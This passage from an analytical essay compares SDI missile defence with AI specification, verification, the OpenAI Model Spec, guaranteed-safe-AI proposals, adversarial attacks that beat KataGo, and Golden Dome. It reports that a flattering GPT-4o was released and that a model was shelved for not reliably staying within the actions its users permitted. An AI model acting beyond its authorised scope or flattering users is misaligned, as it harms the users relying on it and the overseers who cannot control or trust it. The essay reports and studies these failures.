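The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of answers and o3 in 35.5%, and they agreed on 67.5% of them. Two judges with those rates would agree about 51% of the time if they decided at random. One disputed answer gave a parent a science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 rated it acceptable because everything in the curriculum was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because of the omissions. The researchers checked such disputes and attributed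 most to different readings of the text rather than carelessness.

The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use because the team designed the requests to be difficult. They also depend on AI judges, and an answer can fail because training went wrong, even if the document is clear. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since the tests. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but they chose the Model Spec because it was then the only detailed document of its kind that a company had published.

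In most of these cases, the missing information is part of R. People can all know what the parent asked for and what scientists think about evolution, and still disagree about what the model should do. A person with authority could settle the disagreement by adding a sentence to the document, but more data would not settle it. Outsiders could find where such sentences were needed because OpenAI had published the document, whereas they could not have found these gaps by inspecting a reward model's parameters.

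### Stating a requirement and meeting it

A clearly written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for that October, after internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, roughly the actions its users had permitted.

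The requirement here is an old and simple one that most employers expect their staff to meet. OpenAI understood it well enough to test for it, but lacked a training method that made the model meet it dependably. When a conventional program breaks a rule, a programmer can usually find the responsible lines and change them. The developers of a learned component can only retrain it or add restrictions around it, and then repeat the tests.

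The written requirement was still useful because OpenAI had turned it into a test, which it had not done for sycophancy, and the results stopped the release. But even a good test only samples a model's behaviour.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proof instead of samples. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of detailed evaluation. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent researchers. They propose that developers of high-risk systems should have to provide a guarantee with three components:

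- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

This is close to Zave and Jackson's relation, K, S ⊢ R. The world model is K. The safety specification, despite its name, is R, because it describes outcomes rather than outputs. The AI system's behaviour takes the place of S, and the verifier has to show that R follows. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for a world model for the same reason that Jackson argued for domain knowledge. Without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

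Engineers already produce such guarantees for narrow systems, like controllers that must keep a drone inside a safe region. It is much harder to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper ranks safety specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A behaviour document fits level 2, a text in ordinary language that an AI system interprets in a way nobody can inspect.

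Parnas's objection to program proofs applies here too. AI may make verification much easier, as the paper expects, but verification still needs a world model and a safety specification, which SDI's planners could not supply.

The paper replies to one version of this objection, that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. The model can include its own uncertainty. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a system is provably safe for n steps according to the model, the system will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

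(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 this gives about 90% over 100 steps, but only 37% over 1,000. These figures show how weak the guarantee is, provided someone can justify the value of ε. An engineer might estimate ε for a worn door mechanism from repair records, but no records would have shown how likely the Soviet Union was to heat its decoys.

The paper suggests listing a set of possible human behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for every one. Designers could treat an enemy the same way. If the set included heated balloons, the verifier would report, before anyone built the system, that no program could meet the requirement with a temperature sensor and 1,500 interceptors. But someone would still have to think of heating the balloons, as SDI's red teams would have had to.

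The paper also argues that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. People also might not be able to read and check the model that such a system relied on.

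The best reply from proponents of world models is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. The A-7 team gained a lot from listing its assumptions, because the maintainers rejected nearly all of them. The benefit depends on having reviewers who know enough to spot wrong assumptions, as the A-7's maintainers did.

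Seshia, who co-wrote the paper, had already suggested a way to handle concepts that nobody can define. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021), a set of slides, describes a car that brakes automatically when its neural network detects an obstacle. Engineers can require the whole vehicle always to stay more than a certain distance from other objects, without defining "car" or "pedestrian" for the network. This rule does not mention the network's outputs, but it helps engineers decide which of the network's mistakes matter. In simulated tests, one wrong answer was harmless because of where the object was, while another was hazardous. To prove that the car obeys the rule, however, engineers would still need to know when the network fails to detect something, and that information belongs in the world model.

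Dalrymple's employer, the British government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up a research programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. When the paper appeared in 2024, the working examples were narrow systems in settings that engineers could describe. For general-purpose AI, the paper offered a research agenda. AI systems have since become much better at writing programs and proofs, which mainly helps with the verifier. People still have to agree on what counts as harm, and modelling how a chatbot's users will act on its advice still requires knowledge that nobody has written down.

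## Could learning have supplied the requirements SDI lacked?

Training a program to tell warheads from decoys does not require a written account of how they differ, which nobody could give SDI's planners. Learning might therefore have avoided Parnas's objection, but only if the planners had training examples that resembled whatever the Soviet Union eventually launched. In Zave and Jackson's terms, training would produce the specification (S), and the examples would have to supply the missing domain knowledge (K).

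### Parnas on artificial intelligence

The fifth of Parnas's 1985 essays is about AI, which some people hoped to use in battle management. He found two definitions in use. "AI-1" meant using computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. "AI-2" meant a technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode them.

Parnas admired some AI-1 work, but each program came from a close study of one problem, and he saw no general method in it that would help with missile defence. He considered AI-2 dangerous because the experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers added another rule whenever they met a case the old ones did not cover, and eventually nobody could predict when the program would fail. Enthusiasts always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers, and Parnas had read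 that it had become very hard to maintain.

By these definitions, modern machine learning is AI-1 but not AI-2. Parnas put a speech-recognition program based on probability theory in the same class, because it contained no rules of thumb. His criticism of experts' rules therefore doesn't apply to a trained network, although his complaint about unpredictable failures does.

He also raised a problem that affects both kinds of AI. Researchers were tackling tasks that human experts could already do, but some of SDI's tasks had no experts. He asked whether anyone could look at missiles in ballistic flight and reliably tell the warheads from the decoys.

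### Labels without experts

The question still matters because supervised learning needs correctly labelled examples. Annotators can mark pedestrians in a photograph because they recognise people. If nobody can recognise a warhead in sensor readings, annotators can only guess, and training will fit the model to their guesses.

But labels can come from other sources. If American testers launch one warhead and nine balloons, they already know which is which. Re-entry can also provide labels, because, as the Eastport Study Group pointed out, heavy warheads and light decoys separate when they start to re-enter the atmosphere. An American radar tracking a Soviet test could record ten objects in space, and analysts could label those recordings after seeing which object fell like a warhead. A program trained on such data might learn distinctions that no human expert could make.

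Parnas's question therefore does not rule out learning, but the labels must come from events whose outcome somebody knows. In a war, the atmosphere would expose light decoys too late. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a report by physicists and engineers, it strips them away only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

### What each source of examples assumes

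A country's own flight tests provide the most reliable labels but very few examples. The United States now relies on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of 44 interceptors meant to stop a small attack. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests since 1999, each costing $200 million to $300 million, and 11 of them succeeded. In the pedestrian example, it took 3,000 successes to show a miss rate of about 0.1%. At $200 million each, 3,000 intercept tests would cost $600 billion. Testers could collect sensor data more cheaply by launching targets without trying to hit them.

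The tests also left out the difficult cases. A white paper by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, reports that testers used decoys that looked very different from the warhead and stopped using those that had proved hard to distinguish. They also gave the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the target, advance information about what it would encounter. The decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, so a program trained on these flights might learn to pick the object of medium brightness. That rule would fit every example, but an attacker could defeat it by making decoys as bright as the warhead. More varied tests would help, but American engineers would still design the decoys, and an enemy might build different ones.

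Intelligence on foreign missiles can correct some of these assumptions, because it concerns the enemy's own equipment. In June 2024, for example, North Korea launched a missile that it said carried a decoy and three warheads that could be guided separately, though South Korean video suggested that the test had probably failed. Training on such observations assumes that a country will use in war what it has shown in tests, which the American Physical Society gives a reason to doubt. A country might need a flight test to be sure that a decoy resembles a warhead, but it could adequately test a balloon that hides the warhead in a ground facility, where nobody would see it. The data would therefore tend to lack the countermeasures that are easiest to keep secret.

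Simulation can provide millions of labelled examples. If engineers know an object's shape, coating and temperature, they can calculate roughly how it will appear to a radar or an infrared sensor. But people choose which shapes and coatings to include, as they would have in the simulators that the Eastport group wanted for SDI. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the American programme, developed its own models of the threat, and Congress's auditors reported in 2018 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office found that the decoys, debris and numbers of missiles in the simulations still fell short of those in realistic threats.

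Developers can also use self-play, in which an attacking program and a defending program train against each other. When the attacker finds a decoy that works, the defender trains on it, and the attacker has to find another. The developers don't need to think of heating the balloons themselves, provided the simulator allows the attacker to put a heater in one. Self-play therefore relies on the assumptions that the simulated attacker has every option a real enemy would have, and that training will explore those options well enough to find the dangerous ones. The board game Go is a good test of the second assumption, because its rules define every permitted move.

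### The program that lost to weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of search in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

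Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, an opponent could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not inspect the network's parameters. One opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by leading it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

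They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

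In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games in one test against a later version. After more training against that version, it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions with more ring positions and tried two other defences. They trained an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds, and they built a Go program with a different type of neural network. In each case, an attacker trained against the final version still won many games by capturing a ring:

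| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions added, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions added, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| More ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| More ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
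| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the later experiments. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers and their amounts of training differed, and some rates come from only 40 or 50 games. However, every defence failed against at least one new attacker, and searching further ahead reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

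Defending against a known attack was fairly easy. After nine rounds, the defender usually beat all nine attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing they had spent on the defender. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The new attacker used another version of the ring, which a human player would have found no harder than the others. The defender had apparently learned to deal with particular rings but not with rings in general. Similarly, a missile defence trained on nine kinds of balloon might fail against a tenth.

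Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely explore unusual positions. They ruled out one type of neural network as the explanation but did not test self-play directly.

### How far the comparison goes

The Go attackers practised against the program they had to beat, which the Soviet Union probably could not have done with SDI. Without that practice, they did much worse. The ring attacker trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. To practise against SDI, an enemy would have had to steal its software or build a good imitation.

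Once people understood the weakness, however, they could exploit it without a copy of the program. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other players have used the same idea to beat several other programs. A spy who learned that the American filter relied on temperature could have been almost as useful to Soviet designers as a copy of the code.

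A Go attacker can also lose thousands of games while it learns, whereas a country planning a nuclear attack has to succeed on its first attempt. A learned defence might deter an attack even if it had serious weaknesses, provided the enemy could not be sure of finding them. The Eastport group had a similar, modest aim of making Soviet planners less certain of success.

In other ways Go is much easier for the defender. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, and its opponents can't introduce new kinds of stone. A missile defence works from noisy measurements of objects that the enemy designed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates in their experiments are not a sound basis for predicting how many warheads would get through. But the experiments do show that a program can be far better than any human at the game it trained on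 and still have a weakness that weak players can exploit.

### Decoys in 2025

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, studied decoy discrimination in 2010. Aftergood (2016) quotes the panel's definition in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*. It includes telling warheads apart from deliberate decoys and from objects that usually accompany a missile, such as debris.

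The American Physical Society's group asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It did not consider the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces. It concluded that better engineering might make the interceptors more reliable, but that the discrimination problem would "remain unsolved".

Some obstacles to missile defence would remain however the software was written. The kill vehicle's sensor first detects the warhead and the objects around it as points of light, about a minute before impact, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. A learned component might get more information from each point's flicker than a handwritten rule would, but it would have the same sensor. The operators also plan to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead.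 At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects, so if one warhead came with 11 convincing balloons, there would be no interceptors left for the twelfth object.

Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired the group, so the agreement between the two organisations' findings is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The report also quotes a more favourable finding from the Pentagon's testing office, which judged in 2024 that the system had a demonstrated ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The two findings are compatible, because the physicists expect North Korea to use better countermeasures.

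### Golden Dome

The current American programme has a much larger aim. President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence in January 2025. That May, he announced that it would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. By August 2026 the figure had risen to $185 billion, and the Pentagon was citing threats from Russia and China, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*.

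That same month, in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson described the first large-scale tests. He said they were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons. Much of this sounds like verification, in the sense used for the lift. A test of these links can show that a sensor's message reaches the right interceptor in time, but it can't show that the sensor has picked out the warhead.

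Golden Dome is also meant to include interceptors in orbit, as Brilliant Pebbles would have done. Twelve companies are competing to build them and must pass four tests, which General Michael Guetlein, who heads the programme, set out in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. The companies complete a design and test its components, then build a version that can go into space, show that it works there, and show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. All twelve passed the first test. Guetlein said the Pentagon would decide on production only after the fourth, when it would consider whether the interceptors were affordable and could be built in large numbers.

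This is similar to the rival prototypes that the Eastport group recommended, and it should show whether the equipment works. The Straits Times reports that an attempt to intercept a target is due in 2029. How much can be learned about decoys from that attempt will depend on what flies alongside the target. The Space Force has declined to release details of specific capabilities for security reasons, so outsiders have little basis for judging which decoys the requirements assume.

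Senior officers also want AI in the command system, mainly to speed up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Speed is valuable when an attack lasts half an hour, but a faster decision doesn't correct the error if the system has mistaken a balloon for a warhead.

### The case for learning

Learning might have helped SDI most by generating attacks to test the defence. People had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the ring before their program did. A trained attacker, free to vary the shape, coating, temperature and spin of every object, could have tried combinations that SDI's red teams might never have listed. If heated balloons had beaten the simulated defence, engineers would have learned that they needed another sensor. Such a search could have suggested requirements nobody had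 thought to write down, but only for attacks the simulator could represent.

A learned defence could also adapt quickly. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. If the Soviet Union had revealed a new decoy in a flight test, retraining might have taken much less time than rewriting and checking rules by hand, though the retrained software would have needed testing again. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop, so the defender might often have had time to respond. But a new coating or heater might take much less time, and the defender might not see it before the war.

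The argument is strongest for limited and familiar threats. Israel's Iron Dome has faced simple short-range rockets for more than a decade and improved greatly. Its supporters claim that it stops 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Israeli and American defences apparently stopped 60% to 80% of the medium-range ballistic missiles that had not already failed. The American Physical Society, which reports these figures, does not attribute them to machine learning. But repeated attacks with conventional weapons provide training data, including data from misses, which a defender can survive.

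The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in its assessment of Golden Dome that these successes are not evidence that a national defence would work, and the physicists' report supports this view. Iron Dome and most of the other systems intercept missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work, and a single nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

### Evidence that would count

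To show that a learned defence generalises, testers would have to attack it in ways its developers had not seen. The developers would first freeze the software. A separate team, with its own budget and full knowledge of the sensors, would then design decoys and disguises without telling the developers, and launch several missiles at once without announcing the time. The testers would report every result. Current American tests meet few of these conditions. JASON recommended letting outside groups with inside knowledge challenge the system, and the American Physical Society's *Missile Defense Systems* (2022), a statement by its board, calls for rigorous tests in realistic conditions and regular independent review.

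Simulation could provide cheaper evidence. Developers could train the system on every kind of decoy except balloons, test it on balloons, and then do the same for each other family of decoys. If performance collapsed whenever a family was missing, they would have no reason to expect success against one that nobody had imagined. They should also let new attackers train against the finished system, because the Go defenders looked secure when they faced only old attackers. They could then measure how much computing an attacker needed before it began to win.

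Real flight tests would still be necessary, and 20 would be too few. If the defence succeeded in all 20, and the tests were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row. At $200 million to $300 million each, 59 tests would cost about $12 billion to $18 billion, less than a tenth of Golden Dome's budget.

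This limit would apply only to the kinds of attack the test team designed. Using several teams would widen the range of attacks, but the enemy's engineers might still think of one that every team had missed.
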